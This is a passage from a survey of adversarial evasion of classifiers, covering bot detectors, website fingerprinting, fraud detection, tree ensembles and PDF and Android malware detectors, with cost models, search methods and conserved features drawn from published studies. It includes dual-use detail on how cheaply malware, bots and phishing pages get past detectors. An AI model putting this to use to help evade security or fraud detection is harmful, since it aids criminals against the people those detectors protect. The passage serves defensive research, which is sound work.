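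The second experiment is on website fingerprinting, in which someone watching encrypted traffic tries to use the pattern of packets to infer which site a user is visiting. The roles are reversed here, since the classifier is used to invade privacy and evading it protects the user. The nodes of the graph are packet traces, and each edge adds one dummy packet at a cost of 1. No edge removes a packet, because removing one would damage the page.

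The classifier was a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, trained to distinguish visits to 90 censored websites from visits to 5,000 others, which it did with 97.8% accuracy. Its feature mapping interpolates packet counts along the trace, so the cost of adding a packet does not match any norm on the features. Kulynych and colleagues therefore could not use the lower bound from the decision boundary, and instead used hill climbing guided by the classifier's score.

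The search worked on all 577 traces tested, which averaged 1,750 packets. It needed 12 dummy packets on average and never more than 52. Existing defences added as many as 3,000, and all but the highest-overhead ones succeeded only 70% to 80% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because it tailored each trace to one known classifier and nobody tested the results on another.

These numbers are upper bounds on the minimum needed for evasion. The user knows that 12 packets are enough, but six might have been. An upper bound is useful to someone designing a defence against surveillance, but much less useful to the owner of a bot detector, because it doesn't guarantee any minimum level of security.

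### What an attack costs and what it earns

Counting moves gives a week of waiting the same weight as buying one reply. Suppose a step of age costs the bot's owner 5, since an idle account earns nothing, and a reply still costs 1. The cheapest evading account again has two steps of age and two replies, and now costs 2 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 12. The attack makes a profit of 3 if the account will earn 15 before the platform deletes it, but loses 2 if it will earn only 10.

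Kireev and colleagues formalise this comparison. The utility of an attack is its gain minus its cost, and a profit-seeking attacker goes ahead only if

gain − cost ≥ τ

where τ is the smallest profit that makes the attack worth the trouble. At τ = 0 the attacker is content to break even. If the attacker can't influence the gain, this amounts to a separate budget for each example, equal to its gain minus τ. A fraud detector can then tolerate an evasion that costs $20 on a $15 purchase but not on a $2,000 one.

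The same formula can include the risk of discovery. If moderators catch 30% of such bots before they earn anything, an account worth 15 brings in 10.5 on average, less than the 12 it costs. The first position treats the moderator's suspicion as a test that an attack passes or fails, whereas here suspicion lowers the expected gain, so an attack that often fails can still be worth trying if it is valuable enough.

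Real price lists are harder to find. For their bot detector, Kulynych and colleagues used the 2018 rates of online services, which were about $2 for a ghost-written tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. The attacker could buy only these four things. Under those limits, 70% of the bots could evade the detector, at an average minimum cost of $35.70 and a maximum of $281.60. For the high-confidence attack, the share fell to 19% and the average rose to $57.60. Both averages exclude the bots that could not evade the detector, whose cost in this graph is infinite, so neither average measures the detector's overall security.

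Kireev and colleagues also estimated prices for payment fraud, putting a change of device at $0.10, a new email address at $0.20 and a new payment card at $20. They counted the transaction amount as the gain. Against one undefended neural network, an attacker could turn nearly every transaction in the test data into a successful attack, with an average profit of $125. On a dataset of home loans, they counted the whole loan as the gain, and average profits were between $400,000 and $600,000. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that the prices are hypothetical, so the profit figures are better for comparing models than for predicting losses.

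Whether an unprofitable attack is invalid depends on who is attacking. A spammer will drop it, but an operator with political aims may pay 12 for an account that earns 10. The cut-off depends on the attacker's budget, while the cost depends on the moves and their prices. That is a reason to report the minimal cost as a number and judge validity against a stated budget.

### Guarantees for other classifiers

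The distance to the decision boundary is easy to compute only for linear models. For a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, Kulynych and colleagues approximated the boundary by a straight one. Because this approximation can overestimate the distance, the attacks they found were not guaranteed to be minimal, though all of them were. Computing the approximation also took so long that plain A* lost its advantage over uniform-cost search.

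Tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, need a different method. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) translates the search for the lowest-cost evasion into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One set of variables records whether each threshold test in the trees is true, and another records which leaf each tree ends in. Linear constraints keep the two sets consistent and require the sum of the leaf values to produce the verdict the attacker wants. A general-purpose solver then minimises the cost, which can weight each feature differently. The program can also include rules that link features, for example that exactly one of several must be present. However, it does not check whether the attacker can reach the resulting feature vector through a series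 of feasible changes.

No method can quickly find an evading input for every tree ensemble unless P = NP, which would make a vast class of problems believed to be hard easy. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of m clauses with three variables each. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false. If all the clauses are true, the ensemble outputs m. If any clause is false, the output is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. Finding an input with a positive score therefore means solving the 3-SAT problem, and finding the one that requires the smallest change is at least as hard.

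On the task of telling handwritten 2s from 6s, the solver found exact minimal evasions for ordinary boosted trees and random forests, which were the easiest of all the tested models to evade. For a boosted model hardened by training on evasive examples, the solver was still running after a day, so the paper reports the best attack found within an hour. The published robustness of this model is again an upper bound, because an attack that changes the image less may exist.

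The hardened model also shows how much robustness depends on the way the attacker's effort is measured. Its designers trained it against attackers whose effort was measured by the number of pixels they changed, however large each change. It was the most robust model in the comparison by that measure, but clearly easier to evade than the original when they measured effort by the size of the changes.

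Later work has made exact answers much faster to obtain. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) applies A* directly to the trees. Its program, Veritas, picks one leaf per tree and estimates the rest of the score by adding the highest compatible leaf value from each remaining tree. This estimate is never too low, so it serves the same purpose in a search for the highest score as the lower bound above. If time runs out, Veritas still returns an upper and a lower bound on the score an attacker can reach within a given distance. In 12,600 such calculations on handwritten digits, it was more than 1,000 times faster than the previous graph-based method in 59% of cases. By repeating the calculation at different distances, it could prove the minimal distance an attack requires in 99% of cases. Distance here means the largest change to any single pixel, not the total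 change across pixels.

In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues speed up the search for attacks by using the fact that attacks on one model keep changing the same few features. Their method searches only those features first and falls back on the full search if it finds nothing. It still finds an attack whenever the full search can, and it ran about four times faster on average and up to 21 times faster. Without the fallback, the average speed-up was ninefold, but a failed search no longer proves that the model is safe.

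Greedy search, which always makes the most helpful next change, can have another kind of guarantee. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, fix the number of changes and ask how far the attacker can raise the score of the target class. If the score is submodular, meaning that each change helps less the more changes the attacker has already made, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

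This guarantee doesn't directly give the fewest changes needed to evade, and 63% of the best score may not be enough. If a non-negative score has a threshold of 0.5 and the best attack reaches 0.7, greedy search might reach only 0.44 and fail. The guarantee is more useful for ruling out evasion. If greedy search reaches only 0.3, no attack with the same number of changes can exceed 0.3/0.63, or about 0.47, which is below the threshold, so the classifier is safe against all of them.

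But few classifiers qualify. Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for a simplified convolutional network with non-overlapping windows and non-negative output weights, for attacks in which every replacement raises the output of every filter. They also prove it for a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number. The recurrent network in their experiments had 512 hidden units, so the theorem did not cover it.

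Most attackers will settle for a greedy search, which isn't guaranteed to find the cheapest attack. Kireev and colleagues tested a greedy algorithm that chooses the change with the largest gain in classifier score per dollar. They compared its attacks on the fraud data with the minimum-cost attacks found by uniform-cost search. The median greedy attack cost no more than the minimum and the average one cost 1.8 times as much, but a few cost over 100 times as much. A defender who used the greedy result to estimate the security of a single transaction could therefore overestimate the cost of attacking it by a factor of 100.

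### When the graph leaves something out

Every guarantee so far holds only for the given list of moves. Suppose the owner of the toy bot, whose cheapest attack costs 12, finds a seller who charges 3 for an account that is already five steps old. The owner moves the campaign, including its link, to one of these accounts and obtains one reply, which brings the score to 6 − 5 − 2 = −1 and the total cost to 4. The calculation that gave 12 was correct, but the graph had no edge for buying an old account. Kireev and colleagues assume that attackers can buy accounts of the age they want on darknet markets.

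Adding an edge to a graph can only lower the minimal cost or leave it unchanged, so a missing edge can make a classifier look more secure than it is, by any amount. In the dollar experiment, missing edges may have made cheap attacks look impossible. Kulynych and colleagues assumed that the attacker could pay for more tweets but could not delete any, and they left out changes to the apps from which an account posts. Yet in the earlier experiment, where every feature could change, all ten of the minimal attacks that their paper lists altered the list of apps, and four reduced the number of tweets. A bot's owner can presumably make both changes for very little money. These omissions, more than the detector's strength, may explain why 30% of the bots appeared to have no way past it and why attacks for the rest cost $35.70 on average.

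A restricted list of moves can hide an attack. When Cascioli and colleagues confined the search to a small set of features, on average about a sixth of the total, it missed existing attacks in 7.5% of cases on average and 17.1% at worst. These rates are close to a best case, because they chose the features that earlier attacks had used most, whereas a designer who overlooks a move may leave out an important one. Restricting the values a feature can take can also hide attacks. Kireev and colleagues limit continuous features to values on a grid, and they warn that a coarse grid speeds up the search but can miss cheaper attacks between its points.

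Wrong prices do less damage. If every price in the graph is within a factor of two of the truth, so is the cost of every path, and so is the minimum cost. But prices change: a human ghost-writer wrote the $2 reply in 2018, and a language model now writes one for a fraction of a cent. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on each price, since a system that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. But they consider the need to estimate the attacker's costs, budget and gains the main limitation of their defences. When they trained a fraud detector against a budget of $10 and attacked it with a budget of $1,000, the attacker made a high profit.

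A cautious defender includes in the graph every move that might be possible, at its lowest plausible cost. If real attackers can't make some of those moves, the graph underestimates the cost of evasion, which is safer than overestimating it. But the underestimate can be large. Allowing any change at all amounts to assuming an attacker in the continuous feature space, and that assumption underestimated the cost of evading the Twitter detector by a factor of up to 486.

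## Third position: a feature-space model suffices once conserved features are held fixed

To train a classifier against attacks, a defender has to simulate many of them, which is slow with real files. Tong and colleagues use EvadeML, a program that evades PDF detectors by repeatedly altering malicious files and keeping the most promising versions. For each file, it runs up to 20 generations of 48 variants and opens every variant in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the file does. One file can therefore require nearly a thousand sandbox runs, and training repeats the whole search several times. Attacks on feature vectors are faster to simulate because they need neither files nor a sandbox.

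Tong and colleagues therefore look for the least information about real malware that would make the feature-space simulation good enough. They propose a short list of features that the malware must keep, and in their conference slides they call this a "minimal anchoring" of the model.

### Defence as a game

They describe defence as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. The defender moves first by choosing a classifier h. The attacker responds with O(h; D), the evasions that an attack O finds against h, starting from the malicious examples in the dataset D. If u measures what the defender cares about, such as accuracy after the attacker has responded, the defender's problem is

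max over h of u(h; O(h; D))

A detector that catches every bot in today's data can do badly by this measure if each bot has an easy way round it.

The attack O can be any procedure that takes a classifier and returns evasions. A defender can therefore train against a substitute that is easier to compute, then test the resulting classifier against the real attack. Tong and colleagues consider the substitute good if that classifier withstands the real attack about as well as one trained on the real attack. This standard is looser than those of the first two positions.

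Solving the game exactly usually requires continuous features and a classifier with a convenient mathematical form. Most of the detectors in the study have binary features, and all are support vector machines with nonlinear kernels. Tong and colleagues instead approximate the solution by adversarial retraining:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Attack it from each malicious training example and record the resulting feature vectors.
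3. Add the new vectors to the training data as malicious examples, leave out duplicates, and train again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack produces nothing new or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

If retraining stops because the attack produces nothing new, the training data already contain the attacker's responses to the final classifier, so its training error accounts for them. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) shows that this kind of retraining nearly minimises an upper bound on the lowest error any classifier could achieve against the attacker. The result holds even if the attack sometimes misses the best evasion, provided this is rare. It gives less support to a run that stops at the round limit, because the last classifier may have evasions that are not yet in the data.

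### The simulated attacker

The attacker in step 2 starts from a malicious vector x_M and looks for a vector x that minimises

Q(x) = f(x) + λc(x_M, x)

Here f(x) is the classifier's score, c is the cost of the change and λ is the weight on that cost. Tong and colleagues use the squared distance c(x_M, x) = Σ|x_i − x_{M,i}|², which for binary features is the number of features changed. This attacker keeps making the vector look more harmless as long as the improvement outweighs the cost, so it can continue past the decision boundary, where the minimum-cost attacker of the second position stops.

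In most of the experiments λ is 0.005, so changing 100 binary features adds only 0.5 to Q. That is small compared with the gap between an SVM's target scores, which are at least 1 for malicious examples and at most −1 for harmless ones. With λ this small, distance hardly restrains the attacker, so any realism has to come from something other than the distance penalty.

To minimise Q, Tong and colleagues use a local search called coordinate greedy. It picks a feature at random, sets it to the value that minimises Q with the other features unchanged, and repeats until no single change lowers Q. The result may be only a local optimum, so they repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

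For the toy bot detector, take λ = 0.25 and start from the fresh account (0, 0, 1), where Q = 6. Suppose the search picks replies first, then the link, then age:

| Feature changed | Vector (a, r, l) | Score | Cost c | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 1) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| replies to 2 | (0, 2, 1) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| link to 0 | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 5 | 1.25 |
| age to 2 | (2, 2, 0) | −2 | 9 | 0.25 |

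No single change improves on the last row, so the search stops with an account that evades the detector and promotes nothing.

Retraining on such vectors can do harm. A new account with two replies and no link looks like an ordinary newcomer's. If the defender adds that vector to the training data labeled as a bot, the detector learns to flag newcomers.

### What "conserved" means

A conserved feature is one whose unilateral modification, meaning a change to that feature alone, breaks the malicious function. The link in the toy example is conserved because an account that loses its link and gains nothing in exchange no longer promotes the site. A conserved feature may still be replaceable, since an attacker might remove it and restore the function by changing something else at the same time.

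The definition also does not require a conserved feature to distinguish malicious files from harmless ones. Many malicious PDFs name no author, which Tong and colleagues attribute to lazy attackers. A missing author is therefore a useful clue, but it is not a conserved feature, because an attacker can fill in a name without affecting the exploit. The path to a PDF's pages is conserved even though ordinary files have it too, because malware can stop working without it.

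### Finding conserved features

Tong and colleagues use the sandbox to find these features, but only during preparation. They start with SL2013, a detector whose binary features record which paths exist in a PDF's tree of objects. For each malicious file, they delete the objects one path at a time and run what remains. If the sandbox still detects malicious behaviour, the path is not conserved. Otherwise it becomes a candidate. They also record which other paths disappear with it, since deleting an object can cut off everything beneath it.

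They then test each candidate path by replacing its object with one from a harmless file, and keep the path on the list only if this also stops the malicious behaviour. This test is stricter than the definition. If a path has to exist but its contents do not matter, deleting it alone breaks the malware but replacing its object does not, so the procedure drops a feature that the malware needs.

Different files give different lists of conserved features, and a step called forward elimination merges them. It starts with every feature that is conserved in at least one file. It then removes a feature, along with the features that depend on it, if the number of files in which it is not conserved is at least β times the number in which it is. Tong and colleagues set β = 3, so if 40 files all contain a feature, it stays when 11 of them need it and is removed when only 10 do. The final list can therefore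 include features that most files don't need, but Tong and colleagues prefer this to losing features that matter to some of the malware.

The results carry over to other detectors. Hidost, a later version of SL2013, merges paths with similar meanings, so the same merging rules convert the list of conserved paths. PDFRate-B uses binary features based mostly on a file's content and metadata. For this detector, Tong and colleagues delete each conserved path from a file, check which features change from 1 to 0, and then merge the lists as before.

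The lists of conserved features are very short. Tong and colleagues also trained linear SVMs with an l₁ penalty to see whether ordinary statistics could have found the same features. This penalty pushes most weights to zero and leaves only the features most useful for classification.

| Detector | All features | Conserved features | Conserved features in a sparse SVM of equal size | Features a sparse SVM needs to include them all |
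|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 8 | 3 | 510 |
| Hidost | 961 | 7 | 3 | 154 |
| PDFRate-B | 135 | 4 | 1 | 83 |

The sparse SVM selects features that separate the two classes in the training data, but those data do not record what happens when someone removes a feature. More data of the same kind would not fix this. An expert might have guessed some of SL2013's eight conserved features, since four involve JavaScript, but might not have guessed others, such as the path to the pages.

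### Holding the features fixed

With S as the set of conserved features, the attacker's problem becomes

minimise Q(x) = f(x) + λc(x_M, x)

subject to x_i = x_{M,i} for every i in S

The search works as before but skips the features in S. The finished classifier still uses all its features, because the constraint applies only to the simulated attacker.

In the toy example, S contains only l. With λ = 0.25, the search now ends at (2, 2, 1), which scores 0 and keeps its link. The constraint also raises the minimum number of steps from three, which produced a useless account without a link, to four, the minimum for a valid account.

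The equality constraint is a little stricter than its justification supports. Deletion tests show which features malware cannot lose, but the constraint also stops the simulated attacker from adding a conserved feature that a particular file lacks, which a real attacker may well be able to do.

### What an attacker can't change and what an attacker needs

Other researchers also hold features fixed, but often because the attacker does not control them directly. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) divides network traffic features into those the attacker controls directly, those the attacker can influence by repeating behaviour, and those that depend on the remote computer or the network. The simulated attacker changes only the first group, and a further step can recalculate totals that depend on it. *A Three-Axis Stress Test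 of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) lets 23 of 29 features vary, keeps packet and byte counts as non-negative integers, and caps retransmitted bytes at total bytes.

These rules cover what the attacker cannot control. The toy bot's owner can change its link, so a rule based on control would leave the link free to change and again produce the useless account. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) calls its own version "necessary but not sufficient" for a real attack, partly because it does not check that the altered traffic is still malicious. Conserved features fill part of that gap, but they do not replace rules about control. If only the link were fixed, an optimiser could still lower the account's age, which the owner cannot do.

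### Changing the shape of the allowed region

In 2021, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, proposed keeping a limit on distance but making it tighter in some directions than in others. The usual limit ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε becomes

‖Wδ‖_p ≤ ε

where W is a matrix (the paper calls it Ω). One choice of W gives the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 is a move of length 1.03, while raising one and lowering the other is a move of length 4.47. Ordinary distance would give 1.41 for both. The simulated attacker can therefore change the features together far more cheaply than it can pull them apart.

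If the data follow a normal distribution, limiting this distance excludes improbable changes. But a change that is common in the data can still ruin an attack. For example, many ordinary accounts have no link, though an attack may need one.

Another choice gives each feature its own weight and allows larger changes to features that correlate more strongly with the label. This can give conserved features more room to change when they should be held fixed. For example, if nearly all bots and few people link to the promoted site, the link correlates strongly with the label.

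Erdemir and colleagues also train a model in which only certain features may change, and they compare this mask to conserved features. For Windows malware, they allow changes only to the three groups of features affected by known attacks that add bytes to a file, so the mask relies on the defender knowing the attack. They describe the mask as a matrix W with non-zero diagonal entries only for the features that may change. Taken literally, the formula does the reverse, because a zero weight puts no limit on how much a feature can change. Holding a feature fixed requires a separate equality constraint, like the one Tong and colleagues use.

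*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes AURORA, a testing tool that scores simulated attacks by how plausible they are. It gives full weight to altered examples up to a certain distance from the original. The weight falls to a tenth at twice that distance and never reaches zero. A weight that only falls with distance can't solve the bot owner's problem, because the useless account is closer to the original than the nearest valid one is.

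### Rules written as formulas

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, offer a small language for such knowledge. A simple rule compares arithmetic expressions built from features, constants and the original example's values. Larger rules join simple ones with "and" and "or". One rule for web addresses requires the hostname to be no longer than the whole address. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studies explanations of detectors' verdicts, uses similar rules, such as one that sets TCP-only flags to zero when traffic doesn't use TCP.

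Simonetto and colleagues convert each rule into a penalty that is zero when a vector satisfies it:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A ≤ B | max(0, A − B) |
| A = B | \|A − B\| |
| both rules hold | sum of their penalties |
| at least one rule holds | the smaller of their penalties |

A conserved feature is then the simplest kind of equality, with the penalty |x_i − x_{M,i}|.

Feature space loses some of its convenience when the rules are more complex. On a botnet dataset with 360 rules relating features, a gradient attack whose objective penalized rule violations found no evasion that satisfied every rule. Simonetto and colleagues explain that the penalties pulled the search in conflicting directions. Their evolutionary search, which treats evasion, distance and rule violations as three separate goals, succeeded against a neural network on every example.

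*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) recovers much of the speed with an augmented Lagrangian, which raises the penalty on whichever rules the current solution breaks. On network-intrusion data, this method succeeded on 94.4% of examples at about 8 milliseconds per step, while the evolutionary search, with a large population, reached 95.6% at about 554 milliseconds. However, the newer method succeeded less often on loan data (56.6% against 69.4%), and it requires differentiable rules. Like any feature-space attack, either method may return vectors that match no real object.

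### Rules learned from data

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, so some researchers extract them from examples. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, start with a large set of possible rules and delete each one that some training example breaks. Suppose the data contain SSH over TCP, NTP over UDP, and DNS over both. The surviving rules forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, as intended. But if the data contained no DNS over UDP, the rules would forbid that valid combination as well.

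A rule that wrongly forbids valid inputs makes a classifier look safer than it is, as does a missing edge in a transformation graph. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore use the most permissive rules their method can learn, at the risk of allowing some invalid inputs. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes a related approach in *CaFA*, which mines rules from a database, attacks without them and then adjusts the result to satisfy them. The 2025 paper could not use this approach on its own datasets because they have too many constraints for the mining algorithm.

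To preserve malicious behaviour, Sheatsley and colleagues keep each feature within the range observed for that type of attack. In their example, the normalised packet rate of a flooding attack must stay between about 0.75 and 1. This could work well for the toy bot, since a rule learned from bots that all have links would preserve the link. But if all those bots were also new, the same method would forbid the owner to wait for the bot to age, although waiting does it no harm. We can't tell from data about past attacks which features attackers need and which they haven't bothered to change. The sparse SVM fails for the same reason. Tong and colleagues avoid the problem by deleting parts of an attack and checking whether it still works.

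### When the function moves elsewhere

Because conserved features are defined one at a time, the model can't represent an attacker who replaces one with something else that serves the same function. Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* studies attackers who do this, for example by swapping words for synonyms. Deleting a word may spoil a spam message, but replacing it with a synonym does not. If both words are features and the defender knows they are equivalent, the formula language can require at least one to be present.

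The search then needs to change too. Adding the synonym first may bring no benefit and increase the cost, in which case coordinate greedy rejects it. Removing the original word first breaks the rule. The search has to try both changes together, or happen to start from a point that already includes the synonym.

No formula over the features helps if the bot can do its job through something the detector doesn't measure. Suppose the bot's owner has to start the campaign today and can't wait for the account to age. With the link fixed, two replies lower the score only to 2, so no attack succeeds in the model. But the owner can write the site's address in the profile picture, which the detector ignores, and delete the link. The score then falls to 0, and the account still promotes the site. Its vector is (0, 2, 0), the same as the useless account's, so any rule that excludes the useless account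 also excludes this working attack.

The PDF detectors have the same weakness. SL2013 and Hidost record only common paths, and Tong and colleagues describe malicious files whose JavaScript sits on paths that neither detector records. They accept that attackers can get around conserved features, but they argue for using these features in training based on how the resulting classifiers perform against real files.

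### Features that are not yes or no

A binary feature can change in only one way, but a count can change by different amounts, with different effects on the attack. If a feature counts the scripts in a file, going from five to four may leave the attack working, while going from one to zero disables it. Fixing the count at five would rule out harmless changes, and leaving it free would let it drop to zero. The right rule here is count ≥ 1, which the formula language can express once somebody knows the threshold. For a packet rate, the threshold may depend on the target's capacity, which isn't in the feature vector.

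Tong and colleagues define conserved features only for detectors with binary features, not for the version of PDFRate with real-valued features. They suggest that meaningful conserved features may be inherently harder to find in continuous spaces.

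## Fourth position: an attack need only evade and still work

Scano and colleagues return to real files and keep the first position's constraints on available transformations and preserved semantics, but they argue that plausibility and robustness to preprocessing should not be strict requirements.

They write the attack as

minimise f(φ(h(z, t))) subject to ‖t‖₀ ≤ λ

Here t has k entries, one for each available change, set to 1 if the attacker makes that change and 0 otherwise. The function h applies the chosen changes to the app z, and ‖t‖₀ counts them. The limit λ works like a budget in the second position, except that every change counts equally. The formula does not include the app's behaviour. Before searching, the program discards changes that stop the app from building, and afterwards tests compare how the original and modified apps run.

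In the first position's notation, the fourth position leaves Π and Λ empty. The first position accepts only one of the five altered bot accounts compared earlier. The fourth also accepts the account with replies of random letters and the one with a reply from a known bot. It still rejects the account that lost its link and the one with a backdated registration, which the owner cannot produce.

### Filters that detectors do not run

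Under the first position, an attack must withstand steps such as dead-code removal. Scano and colleagues answer that no machine-learning malware detector has implemented these steps so far, citing the Android detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid. Both come from published research, so they are weak evidence about commercial products. In the same paper, however, altering the apps cut detections by roughly half on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many commercial scanners. Many scanners therefore either don't filter out these changes or don't do it well enough. The remaining detections could be due to filters or to something else in the apps.

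They also argue that removing dead code is hard and error-prone. Android calls some parts of an app (callbacks), and an app can choose at run time which function to call (reflection). A filter that reads the code without running it can therefore mistake live code for dead code. No program can decide in every case whether an instruction will ever run, for the same reason that none can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent.

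A defender can tolerate some mistakes by the filter, because it cleans only the copy of the app that goes to the classifier, so an error does not break anyone's app. But an error may delete the evidence that the app is malicious, and an attacker who knows the filter could exploit that.

Other filters are easy to apply. A standard code formatter is safe to run because spaces and line breaks rarely affect what a C++ program does. Quiring and colleagues trained a classifier to identify 204 programmers from the layout of their code alone, and it was right 27.5% of the time on unformatted code and 4.5% of the time after formatting. An attack that depends on layout is therefore much more fragile than one that depends on code the defender can't prove to be dead, and a blanket rule for or against the preprocessing constraint ignores that difference. Scano and colleagues say that techniques from earlier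 work could harden their changes.

### Fooling a detector and fooling a person

On plausibility, their main argument is that evading a classifier and deceiving a human analyst are different goals. They trace this to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, who sort attacks by what the attacker is free to submit:

| Type of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
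|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given example, with changes no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given example, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise worn past security guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or payload | Spam, malware |
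| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". Scano and colleagues cite this finding, using the word "imperceptibility", as a reason to drop plausibility. But plausibility belongs in the third row of the table, not the first, because an altered app can look like an ordinary app without resembling the original. Gilmer and colleagues did find examples for the third row, including the disguise and a hidden command to a voice assistant, played while someone who might become suspicious is in the room.

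Another passage in Gilmer and colleagues' paper supports the fourth position better. It places malware in the fourth row, where human perception may play no part. A malware author needs a program that works and evades detection. The author doesn't need to start from an existing sample, and Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that real authors would limit themselves to small modifications of one. This rule is looser than that of Scano and colleagues, who start from a given app and preserve its behaviour.

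Which row an example belongs in also depends on who is watching. If there were no guards, the disguise would move to the last row. People watching a pirated boxing match tolerate obvious cropping because they want the attack to succeed. Whether a bot needs sensible replies depends on whether a moderator will read them.

Looking ordinary may help an attack even where nothing requires it. Gilmer and colleagues note that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. The second position can express this in terms of profit. Suppose a bot account is worth 20 to its owner, who pays 10 for two steps of age and 2 for two sensible replies, and moderators catch 30% of such accounts before they earn anything. The expected profit is 0.7 × 20 − 12 = 2. If nonsense replies are free but lead moderators to catch half the accounts, the expected profit is 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 0.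 The owner therefore has a reason to buy sensible replies, although an account with nonsense replies still gets through half the time.

### What a larger set of attacks implies

Let V₁ be the set of altered artifacts that meet all four of the first position's constraints, and V₄ the set that meet only the two that Scano and colleagues keep. Removing constraints can't exclude anything, so V₁ ⊆ V₄ and

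min f_t(φ(z′)) over V₄ ≤ min f_t(φ(z′)) over V₁

A detector that flags everything in V₄ therefore flags everything in V₁, so a defender who wants a guarantee should test against V₄. Gilmer and colleagues likewise note that a more powerful attacker can always imitate a weaker one. But an attack in V₄ may fail against a system that filters or reviews what it receives, as with the bot account whose score rises from 0 to 2 when the platform deletes a reply. Someone who claims that a particular deployed system is vulnerable therefore needs to show that the attack survives that system's filters and reviewers.

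This reasoning applies to proofs, not to searches that found nothing. A search of the larger set may get stuck and miss an attack that a narrower search would find. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a classifier appears more robust against a strictly stronger attacker than against a weaker one, and they treat it as a sign that the evaluation was incomplete.

A filter can also create a weakness that neither set captures. For the owner who can't wait for the account to age, two replies lower the score only to 2, so the detector flags the account when its input includes the link. Suppose the platform strips suspicious links from the copy it sends to the detector but leaves them on the public page. The score then falls to 0, and the account gets through with its link still visible to readers. This account is not in V₁, because the filter changes it, and it counts as a failed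 attack in V₄, which leaves out the filter. Robustness to the larger set protects the deployed system only if the test includes the steps that system runs.

### Updates and reviewers

Proponents of the first position can reply that a filter nobody runs today may be running next month. Pierazzi and colleagues make this argument about brittle features, and defenders can learn from a published attack which of those features to change. Such changes matter most to an attacker who wants to reuse one method for a long time, and less to one who can easily generate new variants, as in the "malware as a service" that Pierazzi and colleagues themselves warn about.

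Some systems also have human reviewers. Gilmer and colleagues mention malware classifiers that route files to the right experts. Pierazzi and colleagues designed their Android attack with such reviewers in mind. They avoided obfuscating the malware because that might make it look suspicious. They also allowed each piece of transplanted code to add at most one permission, and never one that Android lists as dangerous.

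They concluded that their apps were plausible "by construction", since nearly all the added code came from real apps. The exception is the opaque predicates, which keep the added code from running. These are conditions that are always false but hard for an analysis program to recognize as false. Scano and colleagues object that opaque predicates are a form of obfuscation, and that nobody has tested whether the resulting apps look ordinary to analysts.

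The objection applies to malware research more widely. Pierazzi and colleagues compare eleven attacks from several fields, six of them on malware, and list no user study for any of those six. Their plausibility entry for a PDF attack is that a reader program can still open the file, and for one of the Windows attacks it is that the added calls raise no errors. These checks show that the file works but don't measure what an analyst would think of it.

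### What people notice

Quiring and colleagues did test plausibility, on altered source code. They gave 15 people, from undergraduates to professional programmers, three unmodified files for reference and six more to classify as original or modified. The participants knew that three of the six were modified. They classified 60% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Professionals also scored 60%, and undergraduates scored 67%. Some participants mistook the original programmer's unused definitions or inconsistent style for signs of tampering.

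Quiring and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to spot, but the study is small. Given how much the participants' scores varied, a 95% confidence interval is roughly 48% to 72%, so the true rate could be no better than guessing or high enough to make a reviewer useful.

Whether plausibility matters depends on the attacker's goal. Quiring and colleagues consider it important when the attacker wants to hide that the code was altered, for example to blame another developer. A programmer who only wants to stay anonymous may not care whether the changes are noticeable.

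A phishing attack works only if it fools a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed 470 people screenshots of webpages and asked which were legitimate. Half saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with real ones. The other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector, some made in the laboratory and some that criminals had used against a commercial product.

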